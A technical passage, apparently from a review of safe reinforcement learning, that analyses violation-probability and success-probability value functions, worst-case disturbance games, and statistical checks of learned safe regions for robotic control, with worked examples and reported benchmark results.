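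The two definitions still differ when every violation has a cost of 1. For example, a 10% chance of staying outside the limits for 100 steps has an expected cost of 10. The definitions agree if the cost is undiscounted and the agent incurs it only at the first violation. They also agree on which states are feasible, since a policy has V_c = 0 exactly when its violation probability is zero.

The later survey by Ganai and colleagues describes the optimal φ as the minimum likelihood of a violation and takes a minimum over actions in the recursion, which would give 0.1 in the example. RESPO's training target has no such minimum and uses the next state that the current policy reaches, so it matches the definition in the original paper. The first action may well be the better choice for a designer who cares about severity, but φ* is then not a lower limit on risk.

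The constraint "V_c(s) = 0 with probability 1 − φ*(s)" is also hard to interpret, because V_c(s) is an average over trajectories and is therefore a fixed number for a given policy and state. If φ*(s) = 0.1, every policy has a positive V_c(s), so none can satisfy V_c(s) = 0. A more useful reading is that the cost of an individual run must be zero with probability at least 1 − φ*(s). The policy would then be no more likely to violate the constraint than the least-cost policy.

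The algorithm does not enforce this second condition either. It only penalises expected cost, using a multiplier that rises in proportion to Q_c(1 − p), where Q_c is the output of the cost critic. Because costs are never negative, an accurate Q_c never makes the multiplier fall. With deterministic transitions and exact probabilities, the multiplier can stop rising, since Q_c becomes 0 in feasible states and 1 − p is 0 in states where a violation is unavoidable. In a state where the lowest achievable violation probability is 10%, both factors stay positive. The multiplier then keeps rising until it reaches its cap or its learning rate decays to zero, and the policy moves toward minimising cost alone.

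RESPO guarantees zero violations only in states where some policy can avoid them entirely, and only if training reaches the intended solution. In other states, the policy is trained for a low expected cost, but a designer cannot set a limit on the violation probability in advance.

### How RESPO performed

Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on six simulated tasks, with five training runs per method and nine million steps per run. They call the setting stochastic, but they use the term even for tasks where only the policy is random. The only disturbance they specify is 5% Gaussian noise, which they added to every transition in a drone task.

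In PointButton, a robot with 76 sensor readings must press certain buttons while avoiding moving objects, fixed hazards and wrong buttons. RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times as many violations. In a task where a two-legged runner must not move too far backward, RESPO earned the most reward of the safe methods and had no violations. In the noisy drone task, a method with an ordinary multiplier earned more reward than RESPO, but its cost stayed near the permitted limit, while RESPO's fell almost to zero. Ganai and colleagues present most of these results as curves, so the exact margins are hard to judge.

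They then changed parts of the method:

- Making p learn ten times faster or ten times slower cut reward by about half and left violations mostly unchanged. With a factor of 100 in either direction, reward fell almost to zero.
- Keeping p but replacing V_c with RCRL's worst violation gave fairly high rewards and very large costs.
- An ordinary multiplier with a cost limit of zero, and no p, gave few violations but almost no reward.

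The last result fits the argument about the rising multiplier. The factor 1 − p slows the multiplier's rise in states that look dangerous, so reward matters for longer.

RESPO can also rank constraints by learning a separate p for each. In one test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time, avoid the walls and stay more than 0.5 m apart. A softer requirement was to stay within 0.8 m of each other for communication. RESPO gave priority to avoiding the walls, and its drones never touched them, but they briefly broke the distance rules to let each other pass. The drones trained with three other methods hit the wall.

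These experiments measure reward and accumulated cost. They do not compare p with the fraction of runs that violate the constraint, so they do not show whether a prediction of 5% means a violation in one run out of twenty.

### The probability of success

Over an infinite horizon, φ can be 1 in every state, even for a good policy. Discounting avoids this but changes what the number means. If the task has a natural end, an agent can learn the probability of reaching the target before any violation. Fontanari and colleagues call this the probabilistic reach-avoid value function:

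- V(s) = 1 if s is in the target
- V(s) = 0 if s violates the constraint
- V(s) = E[V(s')] otherwise

A single sampled next state again gives an unbiased target. The method needs no discount, no formula for the dynamics and no limit on the noise, but it only evaluates a fixed policy and does not improve it.

The equation determines V only if every run eventually reaches the target or a violation. For a parked car that does neither, it reduces to V(s) = V(s), which any number satisfies. Fontanari and colleagues trained a network with violations but no target on a one-legged hopping robot called Hopper. The equation then allows V = 0 everywhere, meaning certain failure, and the network labelled every state unsafe. Of the states tested, 23.6% were safe, 74.6% were unsafe, and the rest were too close to call.

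They compared their method with Lipschitz Continuous Reachability Learning (LCRL), which looks for the worst disturbance within given limits. In the simplest test, a point x on a line moves according to

x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + w),

where the control u lies between −1 and 1. The disturbance w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, cut off at ±4. The point has to reach the interval from −2 to −1 without going below it. If w is always 4, the control can't pull the point into the target, so the worst-case method accepts only states already inside it. If w is 0, its average, full control takes the point from 0 to the target in 70 steps. Because actual noise varies around zero, success is likely from many states that the worst-case method rejects.

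For larger systems, they estimated the true success probability of 1,000 states by simulating 4,000 runs from each. A state counted as successful if that probability was at least 99%. In a race between two drones, with 12 state variables, the probabilistic method had fewer missed alarms (unsuccessful states accepted as successful) and moderately fewer false alarms than LCRL at the standard thresholds. LCRL could match its missed-alarm rate only with a stricter threshold, which raised LCRL's false-alarm rate above 6%.

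In the Hopper task, the robot had to reach a line without falling while random disturbances changed its speed by up to 0.15 m/s. LCRL's median rate of missed alarms was about 4% higher. The probabilistic method had almost no false alarms.

The test favours the probabilistic method, since that method tries to estimate whether a state has a 99% success rate under random noise. The missed alarms are more informative, because an exact worst-case method would have none. A state that succeeds under every allowed disturbance also succeeds with probability 1 under random ones. Fontanari and colleagues suggest that the disturbance LCRL learned was not the worst one. Their own method took 30,647 seconds in total on Hopper, against 361 for LCRL, although more time did not improve LCRL.

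They also used the learned probability to decide when a cautious backup policy should take over from a fast one. The table gives the average number of successes in 100 runs, over 11 repetitions:

| Largest disturbance | Fast policy alone | With backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 97.1 | 99.1 |
| 0.15 m/s | 90.8 | 97.2 |
| 0.20 m/s | 83.1 | 91.0 |

The backup took over when its predicted probability of success fell below 99%. Even at 0.15 m/s, the level used in training, the success rate was only 97.2%. Fontanari and colleagues attribute the gap to the fast policy visiting states unlike those in the training data. Repeated switching could also lower the success rate, because the 99% applies to a run that the backup completes by itself. If the fast policy resumes control after each rescue, every rescue can add another 1% risk, and ten such rescues would reduce the success rate to about 90%.

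### Certificates for a required success rate

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the policy as well. The agent has to reach a target safely with probability at least q and, subject to that, minimise a cost such as battery use. From states where no policy can achieve that probability, it should make success as likely as possible.

They use a probability certificate, a function that is never above the true success probability. The simplest one discounts the recursion for the success probability, setting V(s) = γE[V(s')] outside the target and the unsafe set. Its value is the average of γ^T over all runs, where T is the time taken to reach the target and failed runs count as 0. Since γ^T is at most 1, this average can't exceed the success probability. Discounting can therefore only underestimate the probability of success, whereas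 discounting φ makes states look safer than they are.

This certificate gives little guidance before the agent first reaches the target, so Pan and colleagues use a richer backup,

V(s) = max{h(s), min{g(s), γE[V(s')]}}.

Here h is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, for some constant M > 0, while g is −M in the target and positive elsewhere, where it can vary with the distance to the target. They prove that the success probability is at least −V(s)/M whenever V(s) < 0.

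The bound becomes weaker the longer success takes. Pan and colleagues use γ = 0.999, so a state from which success is certain but takes 693 steps has a certificate just below q = 0.5. They correct for this by dividing the certificate by C(s), the average of γ^T over successful runs only, which they learn with another network.

They state that the corrected number is not a certified bound, though with exact values it would still be a lower bound on the success probability. The certificate is at most the average of γ^T with failures counted as 0, which equals the success probability times C(s). Dividing the certificate by C(s) therefore gives at most the success probability. But the learned C(s) can be too low, which inflates the result, and it is learned only from successful runs.

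The training target also takes the minimum with g for one sampled next state, whereas the theorem averages over next states first. Suppose the next step reaches the target with probability 75% and an unsafe state otherwise, and g = 0.1M. Averaging first gives a certificate of about 0.50. With sampled targets, an unsafe next state contributes only 0.1M instead of almost M, and the certificate is about 0.72. Both are below 0.75, and the argument for the bound works for either backup, so the mismatch makes the estimate less cautious here but still valid.

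Pan and colleagues tested their algorithm, RAPCPO, with 10% Gaussian noise on the actions of Hopper and of a running robot called HalfCheetah, and without noise on other tasks. With the same number of iterations, these were the fractions of runs that reached the target safely:

| Task | Simple discounted recursion | Richer backup |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, with noise | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| Hopper, with noise | 32.2% | 94.3% |
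| PointGoal | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| FixedWing | 47.1% | 87.6% |

Both columns include the correction for late arrival. The richer backup exceeded the required 50% on every task, but these figures are averages over runs, and the constraint applies to each starting state.

RAPCPO also had lower costs and higher success rates than RESPO and other methods on the two noisy tasks. RESPO and two of the other methods needed the problem reformulated with an explicit cost limit, which Pan and colleagues set to RAPCPO's average cost. The results for these three methods reflect how well they suit this kind of task as well as how well they handle noise.

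On Hopper with q = 0, the robot saved energy by hardly moving. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave high success rates at moderate cost, and from 0.8 upward the cost rose sharply for little extra success. In practice, q works more as a weight between cost and success than as a precise tolerance, so setting q = 0.3 does not produce a policy that succeeds 30% of the time.

### Severity

A violation probability counts a scratch and a serious crash equally. If a crash is certain, φ is 1 whatever the agent does, so φ gives the agent no reason to brake. The discounted version distinguishes between actions, but only by how long they delay the violation. If a car can scrape a barrier now or hit a wall ten steps later, E[γ^τ] is lower for hitting the wall. RESPO needs V_c for such states because V_c includes the size of each violation.

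Success probabilities have a similar weakness. A robot that never arrives and a robot that hits someone on the way both count as failures, so a higher success rate may mean only that fewer robots get stuck.

For a fixed policy, an agent can recover the severity by learning several probabilities at once. Let φ_z(s) be the probability that h ever exceeds z from state s. It follows the same exact recursion, with an indicator that is 1 when h(s) > z. A network with outputs for z = 0, 1 and 5 m would estimate how likely the car is to pass each level, and with enough levels it would describe the whole distribution of the worst violation. But the car exceeds higher levels less often, so the outputs that matter most have the fewest examples to learn from.

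### Estimating rare violations

If each of n independent runs has probability φ of a violation, the observed violation frequency has a relative standard error of about 1/√(nφ). Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 10% therefore takes about 100,000 runs. If n runs produce no violation, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that φ is below about 3/n. To support a claim that φ is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million runs without a violation.

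In the simulations of Fontanari and colleagues, this quickly becomes a problem. They used a 99.5% confidence interval for each state. With 4,000 runs, the interval lies entirely above a success probability of 99% if there are at most 22 failures, and entirely below it if there are 58 or more. Results in between are unclear. If the required probability were 99.9%, even 4,000 runs without a failure would not be enough. It would take nearly 7,900 for each of the 1,000 states.

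A network can also miss a rare risk because predicting zero barely increases the training error. If φ = 0.001, predicting 0 instead of 0.001 raises the average squared error by only 0.000001. The randomness of the outcomes alone contributes about a thousand times as much error.

Choosing between actions makes underestimates more likely. Suppose ten actions each have a violation probability of 0.001, and the agent has tried each one 1,000 times. There is a 99% chance that at least one action has shown no violations, in which case an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate will take that action's risk to be zero.

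The recursion can reduce the number of runs needed if training can start from dangerous states. Suppose 1% of drives lead to a skid and 1% of skids lead to a crash, so φ is 1 in 10,000. In 20,000 complete drives, a tester would see about two crashes. If 10,000 drives started in normal conditions and 10,000 started in a skid, the tester would see about 100 skids in the first group and 100 crashes in the second. Multiplying the two frequencies gives φ to within about 14%. This works only if the simulator can reproduce the skids that happen in normal driving, since the risk of a crash may depend on how the skid began.

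## Treating randomness as an adversary

An agent doesn't need to estimate how rare a violation is if it plans for the worst outcome every time. Whatever is random in the environment, such as a gust of wind, becomes a disturbance d that can take any value in a bounded set D, which the designer chooses. The state, the action and the disturbance together determine the next state s'. The agent then acts as if an opponent picked each disturbance to do the most harm:

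V_h(s) = max{h(s), min over a of max over d of V_h(s')}.

This backup contains no expectation, so it has no averaging error. With an average over next states, it mattered whether we took the maximum with h(s) before or after averaging. Here both steps are maxima, and for any action

max{h(s), max over d of V_h(s')} = max over d of max{h(s), V_h(s')}.

V_h(s) is therefore the largest h that the opponent can force. In the three-state example, where A leads to B or C, the opponent moves the system from A to C and then to h = +1. A therefore gets the value 1, and the safety margin in B no longer lowers it.

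A learner can store Q_h(s, a, d), with the disturbance d as an extra input. One observed step then gives the right target, because s, a and d together determine the next state. But the learner needs the disturbance that occurred as part of its data. A simulator that applies the disturbance itself can provide it, but a driving log rarely includes how slippery the road was.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* that discounting makes this backup a contraction too. They then assume γ is close enough to 1 for the result to represent the undiscounted value. If γ is too small, a state can look safe even though the opponent can force a violation after many steps.

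### What the region guarantees

If V_h(s) ≤ 0, the constraint holds now, and some action leads to a state s' with V_h(s') ≤ 0 whichever disturbance from D follows. The same is true at s', so the agent can satisfy the constraint forever by choosing such an action at every step. Li and colleagues call the set of all states with V_h(s) ≤ 0 the maximal robust invariant set.

The guarantee doesn't depend on probabilities, so the disturbances may follow an unknown distribution, depend on one another or react to the agent's actions. If they are random but always stay within D, the violation probability is zero. On the icy road, the opponent always chooses the weaker braking, so the region is the same as under the strict definition.

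In the backup, the agent moves first and the opponent responds, which is the cautious order. Suppose a drone and the wind can each shift the drone by up to 10 cm per step. If the drone saw each gust before moving, it could cancel the gust and stay in place. When the wind responds to the drone's move, it can push the drone 10 cm away, but no farther, because the drone can cancel the previous push at each step. Randomizing the drone's moves wouldn't help, because a guarantee has to cover the unluckiest move.

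If the steps were ten times shorter, the drone would lose only 1 cm. In continuous time, the order makes no difference if the control and the disturbance enter the dynamics separately. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) uses this condition.

### How a wider bound shrinks the region

Suppose a slope or tailwind can also accelerate the braking car toward the wall by up to w m/s². In the worst case, full braking then slows the car at only 8 − w m/s², and its stopping distance is v²/(2(8 − w)). The last column of the table gives the share of states that are feasible, among those with speeds up to 20 m/s and gaps up to 100 m.

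| Largest push w (m/s²) | Smallest safe gap at 20 m/s | Feasible share of states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 m | 92% |
| 2 | 33 m | 89% |
| 4 | 50 m | 83% |
| 6 | 100 m | 67% |
| 7 | 200 m | 47% |
| 8 | none | 0% |

The safe region shrinks slowly as w increases, then abruptly. At w = 8 only a parked car is safe, and above 8 the region is empty, because the push can move even a parked car into the wall.

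Whether a bound is too cautious depends on both the size of the pushes and how they vary over time. Suppose w = 6 and the push is equally likely to take any value from 6 m/s² toward the wall to 6 m/s² away from it. If the push changes independently every tenth of a second, the pushes largely cancel. The car then stops in about 25 m, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 m, so a gap of 40 m is ample and the required 100 m is excessive. If the push stays the same throughout the stop, as on a steady slope, the car needs more than 40 m in 25% of cases. The adversarial region covers both cases, so the designer doesn't have to know which applies.

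### Training an agent against an opponent

For systems too large for a grid, both players can be neural networks. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains a controller and a disturbance agent against each other in simulated games, from which a shared critic learns the safety value. Training adjusts the controller to reduce the worst violation and the disturbance agent to increase it. A leaderboard ranks the policies by their results against one another.

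Hsu and colleagues don't trust the resulting controller by itself, so they add a filter. Before the car takes an action for its task, the filter simulates that action followed by the learned safety policy. It then computes forward-reachable sets, which contain every state the car could reach along the way under disturbances, and enlarges them by the car's outline. The filter allows the action only if these sets touch no obstacle. The guarantee therefore depends on the check and the disturbance bound, and it holds even if the networks are wrong. The largest system in this work has five state variables, according to a survey by Ganai and colleagues.

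Li and colleagues train against two opponents, one that tries to break the constraint and one that tries to lower the reward. They use a safety policy to minimize the worst violation, and its value determines the region. A separate task policy copies the safety policy outside the region and maximizes its worst-case reward inside it, where it uses only actions that keep it in the region under every disturbance. They prove that, for finitely many states and deterministic dynamics, the region never shrinks during training and both policies converge to the best possible ones.

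The neural version, DRAC, weakens the theory's safety test. In the theory, an action is safe only if it withstands the disturbance that is worst for that action. But DRAC's safety opponent chooses a disturbance from the state alone, and it trains against the safety policy's action. Suppose the safety policy steers a car left and the opponent has learned to produce wind toward the left. If the task policy steers right, the danger is wind toward the right, but DRAC tests the action against wind toward the left, which reduces the danger.

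Li and colleagues tested DRAC on a pole balanced on a cart, a racing car and a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. The disturbances could reach half of the control range on the cart and a quarter on the car. Over five training runs, DRAC and a version without the reward opponent were the only methods that stayed safe both without disturbances and under attacks on either safety or reward. Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) stayed safe without disturbances but not under attack. DRAC also earned more reward than RCRL without disturbances, so training against an opponent did not make it overly conservative on these tasks.

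The attacks came from the opponents that had trained alongside DRAC. These attacks also defeated other policies, which is good evidence that those policies are fragile but weaker evidence that DRAC is safe, since a new opponent trained against the finished DRAC policy might find attacks that the original opponents missed.

### Random transitions and an opponent together

Rao and colleagues keep both kinds of uncertainty. In their setting, an opponent chooses the disturbance, and the next state is still random after that. They also combine reward and safety in one joint value Q. Let r be the reward, between 0 and R_max, and let Q_h be the safety value of the current policy. V(s') is the joint value of the next state when the agent picks the best action and the opponent then picks the worst disturbance. With a scale factor K > 0, the recursion is

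Q(s, a, d) = (1 − γ) min{r, −Kh(s)} + γ min{r + E[V(s')], −KQ_h(s, a, d)}.

If the action is safe by a wide margin, −Kh and −KQ_h are large, so both minima equal their reward terms and the formula reduces to the usual r + γE[V(s')]. If the action is unsafe, Q_h is positive for some disturbance, and for a large enough K the negative term −KQ_h outweighs any reward in the first term. An agent that picks the action with the highest worst-case joint value therefore avoids unsafe actions and otherwise pursues reward.

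If K is too small, the agent becomes overcautious near the boundary. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the future is worth about 100. For a route with a safety margin of 0.1 and K = 100, the safety term caps this at 10, so the agent may choose a less rewarding route farther from danger. To rule this out, the theorem on optimal reward requires

K ≥ (2 − γ)R_max / ((1 − γ)δ),

where δ is the smallest margin that any policy in the safe configuration leaves anywhere in the region. For δ = 0.1, K has to be at least 1,010. If the region contains a state exactly on the boundary, such as the braking car at 25 m, δ is zero and no finite K is enough. The lost reward then vanishes as K grows, provided that demanding a tiny margin costs little reward.

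A tiny change in Q can switch the policy to a different action, and the new policy may have a very different safety value. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value faster than Q, so that it can catch up after each switch. They use the same kind of condition on the learning rates as RCRL.

The safety theorem concerns joint values that separate actions correctly. These values are at least zero for every action that is certain to stay in the largest feasible region, and clearly negative for at least one disturbance if the action might leave it. If learning starts close enough to such values, the distance to them shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)t) in the idealised learning dynamics. The learner must therefore have almost solved the safety problem already, and the theorem doesn't show that training from random values gets there. The proof also requires unbiased training targets,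 which random transitions generally rule out.

Rao and colleagues write that the final policy maintains "safety at all times". More precisely, an agent that starts in the region stays there with probability 1 under every sequence of disturbances. Because this guarantee also allows no chance of leaving through random transitions, unbounded noise can still make the region empty, whether the designer treats the noise as a disturbance or as part of the transitions.

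Whether noise is modeled as random or as a disturbance chosen by an opponent affects what the agent learns, because the backup averages over random transitions but uses the worst disturbance. On the icy road, if the braking force is random, the safety value is below zero for gaps of about 26 m or more, although safety with probability 1 requires 50 m. If the opponent chooses the braking force, the value is below zero only from 50 m. A designer who wants certainty should therefore model as much of the noise as possible as a disturbance.

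The neural version, JointSAC, follows the ISAACS training scheme closely. Rao and colleagues tested it on 11 simulated robot tasks with an adversarial disturbance, using five training runs and 300 test episodes per run. The table gives average reward and average cost for four of the tasks:

| Task | JointSAC | Separate safety filter | Proximal policy optimization with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
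| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 / 0.00 | 1,000 / 0.00 | 506 / 0.60 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 1,178 / 1.52 |

JointSAC earned more reward than the filter on 10 of the 11 tasks. The two methods had similar safety records. Each had a cost of 0.00 on seven tasks, though the filter's highest cost, 0.35, was above JointSAC's. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, JointSAC had about 45 violations in 1,500 episodes on Hopper. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.08, which suggests that one of the five runs caused most of these violations.

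These costs are low, but the guarantee requires them to be zero. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that using neural networks breaks the strict guarantee, and that they have to tune K by trial because very large values can make training unstable. As in the offline benchmarks, the physics engines are normally deterministic, so the tests provide little evidence about random transitions.

### Ruling out actions after one violation

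An agent can also get a worst-case guarantee without a model of the disturbances. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min, Bazerque and Mallada give the agent a damage signal that is 1 when a transition breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. Let U(s, a) be 1 if damage has a positive probability after action a, however well the agent acts later, and 0 if the agent can avoid it with certainty. Then

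U(s, a) = max over possible s' of max{damage on the way to s', min over a' of U(s', a')}.

This is the adversarial backup with the set of possible next states in place of D. The paper's formula uses an expectation, but it scores an unsafe action as minus infinity. Any positive probability of that score makes the expectation minus infinity, so the expectation acts as a worst case.

The algorithm starts by treating every action as safe. It tries an action it hasn't yet ruled out in some state and observes one transition. If the transition causes damage, or leads to a state where every action has been ruled out, the algorithm permanently rules out that action in the state where it started. With a table of exact states, it never rules out a safe action, but it can discover violations only by experiencing them.

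For |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of samples until it has found every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) · |S||A|/ρ · log(|S||A| + 1),

where ρ is a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities and L is the longest delay before an unsafe action can show its damage. For 28,224 pairs, ρ = 0.01 and L = 10, this gives about 320 million samples. The paper calls the bound loose. Still, rarer outcomes take longer to find, and until the agent has seen them, its region is too large.

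A positive tolerance makes the search slower still. Under the strict rule, the agent needs ten trials on average to reject an action that causes damage in 10% of trials. Suppose the designer instead accepts damage in up to 10% of trials, and requires that an action with a 5% risk of damage be wrongly rejected at most 5% of the time. The paper's bound then allows an average of about 146 trials to reject an action just above the 10% limit.

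In the paper's experiment, a simulated robot crosses a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot first spent two million episodes learning which actions are unsafe, then learned to reach a goal and succeeded in all 100 test runs. A robot trained with ordinary Q-learning for 50,000 episodes, without that preparation, succeeded in 49 of 100. The first robot also kept farther from the obstacle, which may be partly because of the grid. Each cell covers many positions, and a single collision from one of them rules out the action that caused it for the whole cell.

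*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* extends the recursion to count damage. If an action may cause one unit of damage and lead to a state where two more could follow even if the agent acts optimally, the agent needs a damage budget of three. Like the undiscounted safety Bellman equation, this recursion has many false solutions, and the paper proves that starting from zero everywhere leads to the correct one.

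### Is the worst case too cautious?

Ganai and colleagues warn that planning for worst-case disturbances can give "excessively conservative solutions", and they consider random dynamics a more reasonable setting. The comparison by Fontanari and colleagues supports this warning, since the worst-case method rejected many states from which success was likely. DRAC's rewards show that this conservatism can do little harm when the disturbances are weak compared with the controls, but the braking car shows that the harm grows quickly when they are not. A probabilistic method can accept more states, but it requires information about how disturbances are distributed and how one depends on the next. If that information is wrong, a 40 m gap that seems ample can be dangerous, as it was on the steady slope.

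The worst-case method requires less information, but it needs a correct bound on the disturbance. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* lets a robot take any action inside the region, provided that it takes the safest action at the edge and the bound is correct everywhere. Designers can estimate the bound from data. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) does this for a learned model of the environment, where the opponent disturbs the model's predictions within a range calibrated on data. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) starts with a single bound on the model's error and then replaces it with a less conservative one.

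An estimated bound can still be too low. If a designer records 1,000 independent pushes and uses the largest as the bound, the next push has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. At ten pushes per second, a push exceeds the bound about once every 100 seconds. One such push need not cause a crash, but the guarantee no longer applies.

No bound on disturbance size is correct for unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) limits the opponent's total effort instead of each disturbance. For a disturbance of size d, the effort can be d²/2, so a budget of 8 allows one push of size 4 or four pushes of size 2. The method learns how much effort the opponent would need to force a violation from each state, and its filter keeps this amount at or above the remaining budget. However, random noise uses up the budget over time. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 uses an average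 of 0.5 per step, so a budget of 50 lasts about 100 steps.

Even with the right bound, a learned opponent may be too weak. Against a fixed policy, the violation an opponent finds is at most the true worst case, so a weak opponent can only make the safe region look too large. For example, if the opponent has only learned to blow a car to the left, the estimate will leave out collisions with a barrier on the right.

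The leaderboard in ISAACS reduces this risk by testing the controller against several opponents. *MAGICS* (2024) changes the training itself so that each player's update accounts for how the others respond, and proves that training converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. This rules out endless cycling near the equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the opponent has found the worst disturbance. If small changes to a leftward gust only make it less harmful, training can settle on that gust even when a rightward one would do more harm.

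## Checking a learned feasible region

A convergence theorem assumes an algorithm that keeps learning forever, with exact values and, in most of these papers, deterministic transitions. A trained network comes from one finite run in which those assumptions hold only approximately. The theorem can't show that this network classifies a particular state correctly, so someone has to check the network itself.

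### Three sources of error

Approximation error is the difference between the network and the function it should represent. If the true boundary for a car at 20 m/s is a gap of 25 m and the network places it at 24 m, the network classifies some doomed states as feasible, no matter how much data it was trained on. Discounting also moves the boundary, even for a perfectly trained network.

Finite data causes a different error. If the training data happens to contain no icy roads, even a network that fits it perfectly has no information about ice.

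The model of the randomness can also be wrong. For the braking car, a gap of 40 m was ample if the push from wind or a slope changed at every step, but too small in 25% of cases if the push stayed the same throughout the stop. A simulator that wrongly assumes the push changes at every step therefore underestimates the risk. A dataset of shuffled single steps can't reveal the mistake unless the state includes the slope, because the steps look the same in both cases.

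A larger network or longer training can reduce the approximation error, and more data reduces the sampling error. None of these corrects an inaccurate simulator. Extra samples from it only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

### Counting violations in test runs

The simplest check treats the policy as a black box. The tester draws starting states at random from the region the network accepts, runs the policy from each for T steps, and counts the runs with a violation.

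If the true violation rate were 0.1%, n independent runs would all be safe with probability 0.999^n, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. Zero violations in 2,995 independent runs therefore support a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. This confidence level means that a policy with a violation rate of 0.1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Allowing one violation raises the number of runs needed to about 4,740. At one minute per run, 2,995 runs take about 50 hours.

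The tester has to fix the policy and the number of runs in advance. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each with a violation rate of exactly 0.1%, and gives each one this test. There is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the team may then deploy it with the false claim that its violation rate is below 0.1%.

The test covers approximation error and random transitions together, and it needs no formula for the dynamics. But the result applies only to runs of T steps in the environment used for the test.

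The claimed failure rate is also only an average over starting states. Suppose the network accepts a thin strip of doomed states along the boundary, which makes up 0.05% of its region. If the policy fails from every state in the strip and from no other, the claim that it fails less than 0.1% of the time is true. But an agent that uses the region as a filter, and pursues reward until the filter stops it at the boundary, may enter the strip in almost every run.

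One remedy is to test the complete system, including the part that pursues reward, from its real starting states. Another is to split the region into groups, such as bands of states at different distances from the boundary, and test each group separately. For 95% confidence in all 20 groups at once, each group needs 5,989 runs without a violation. Each group's result is still an average over the states in that group.

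### Conformal prediction

Ma and colleagues check a policy by predicting where it will go and how wrong the prediction might be. Their method, ReCORS, has three steps:

1. A network learns to predict the next state.
2. The policy runs in the real environment from 1,000 random starting states, and the errors of the predicted trajectories determine the width of a tube around each prediction.
3. For 2,000 new starting states, the method predicts the trajectory and checks whether its tube touches the unsafe set.

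The second step uses conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a bound on the next one. A run's error is the largest weighted error over its time steps, so the bound covers the whole trajectory. If the next run comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 recorded runs, its error is equally likely to take any rank among all 1,001. It therefore exceeds the 901st smallest recorded error with probability at most 10%. Each recorded run has to come from the policy under test, so further training makes the old errors invalid.

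The network predicts only one next state, but the width of the tube accounts for random transitions. For the car that slides 2 m left or right into a barrier, the network again predicts the safe middle of the lane. But the recorded errors are all about 2 m, so the tube reaches both barriers and the check correctly fails.

If x is the fraction of new starting states that pass, the paper's lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

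(x − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

Here N = 2,000 is the number of new starting states, α = 0.1 is the chance that a trajectory leaves its tube, and δ = 0.05 is the chance that the 2,000 states are misleading. Even if every state passes, the bound is only about 83%. By comparison, 1,000 real runs without a violation would directly support a safety rate of 99.7% at 95% confidence. Unlike those runs, the tube gives a prediction for each starting state, and ReCORS can train the policy to keep the tube away from the unsafe set.

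The theorem assumes that the tube is reliable for every starting state, but conformal prediction makes it reliable only on average across starting states. Suppose 10% of starting states are on ice, where the trajectory always leaves the tube, and the rest are on dry road, where it never does. Coverage is 90% on average but zero on ice. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this in general, because continuous tasks rarely provide several runs from exactly the same state.

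Because coverage holds only on average, the overall bound should subtract α rather than multiply by 1 − α. If half of all starting states pass the check and α is 10%, multiplying gives 45%. But every icy state could be among those that pass, and then only 40% of runs are sure to be safe. Even with the factor 1 − δ, an unlucky sample can give a bound above the true probability, so the result holds only with a stated confidence.

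Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS in seven settings. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the method guaranteed a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On the drone tasks, RESPO also had long guarantees, but only because its drone hardly moved. On a running robot, two other methods earned more reward than ReCORS but had weaker guarantees.

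### Scenario optimization

Scenario methods state their two probabilities separately. The designer picks the tightest bound that holds for N random samples. A theorem then guarantees, with confidence 1 − β, that a new sample breaks this bound with probability at most ε. So ε describes future samples, and β is the chance that the N samples were too unrepresentative for the claim about ε to hold. It is enough to have

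N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of quantities the designer chooses.

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check a learned policy for a drone race with 12 state variables. One drone has to overtake an opponent without entering the air pushed down by the opponent's rotors. The paper sets ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, which gives N = 158 for d = 1.

The global check measures how far trajectories drift apart when they start close together and use the same actions. It takes the largest drift among 158 random pairs and reduces the safety margin of each predicted trajectory to allow for it. If the constraint function changes by at most L per metre and the drift is at most Δ, the margin shrinks by at most LΔ. A state passes if the drone still reaches its target safely with the reduced margins.

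This is cautious, so a local check tries to recover some of the rejected states. It draws a ball around a boundary point of the accepted region and runs the policy from 158 random states inside. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude that state and repeats the test. Smith and colleagues do not give a proof for the whole sequence of attempts, which they leave to future work, but the risk from repetition is small. If more than 10% of the states in a fixed ball fail, the chance of 158 successes in a row is about 6 in 100 million.

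The proof for the global check has a larger gap, because it treats the bounds at separate time steps as if they held together with the same ε. The 158 pairs are enough to bound the drift at one step, but the check needs a bound at every step. For the 30 steps used in the timing test, the same formula with d = 30 requires about 740 pairs.

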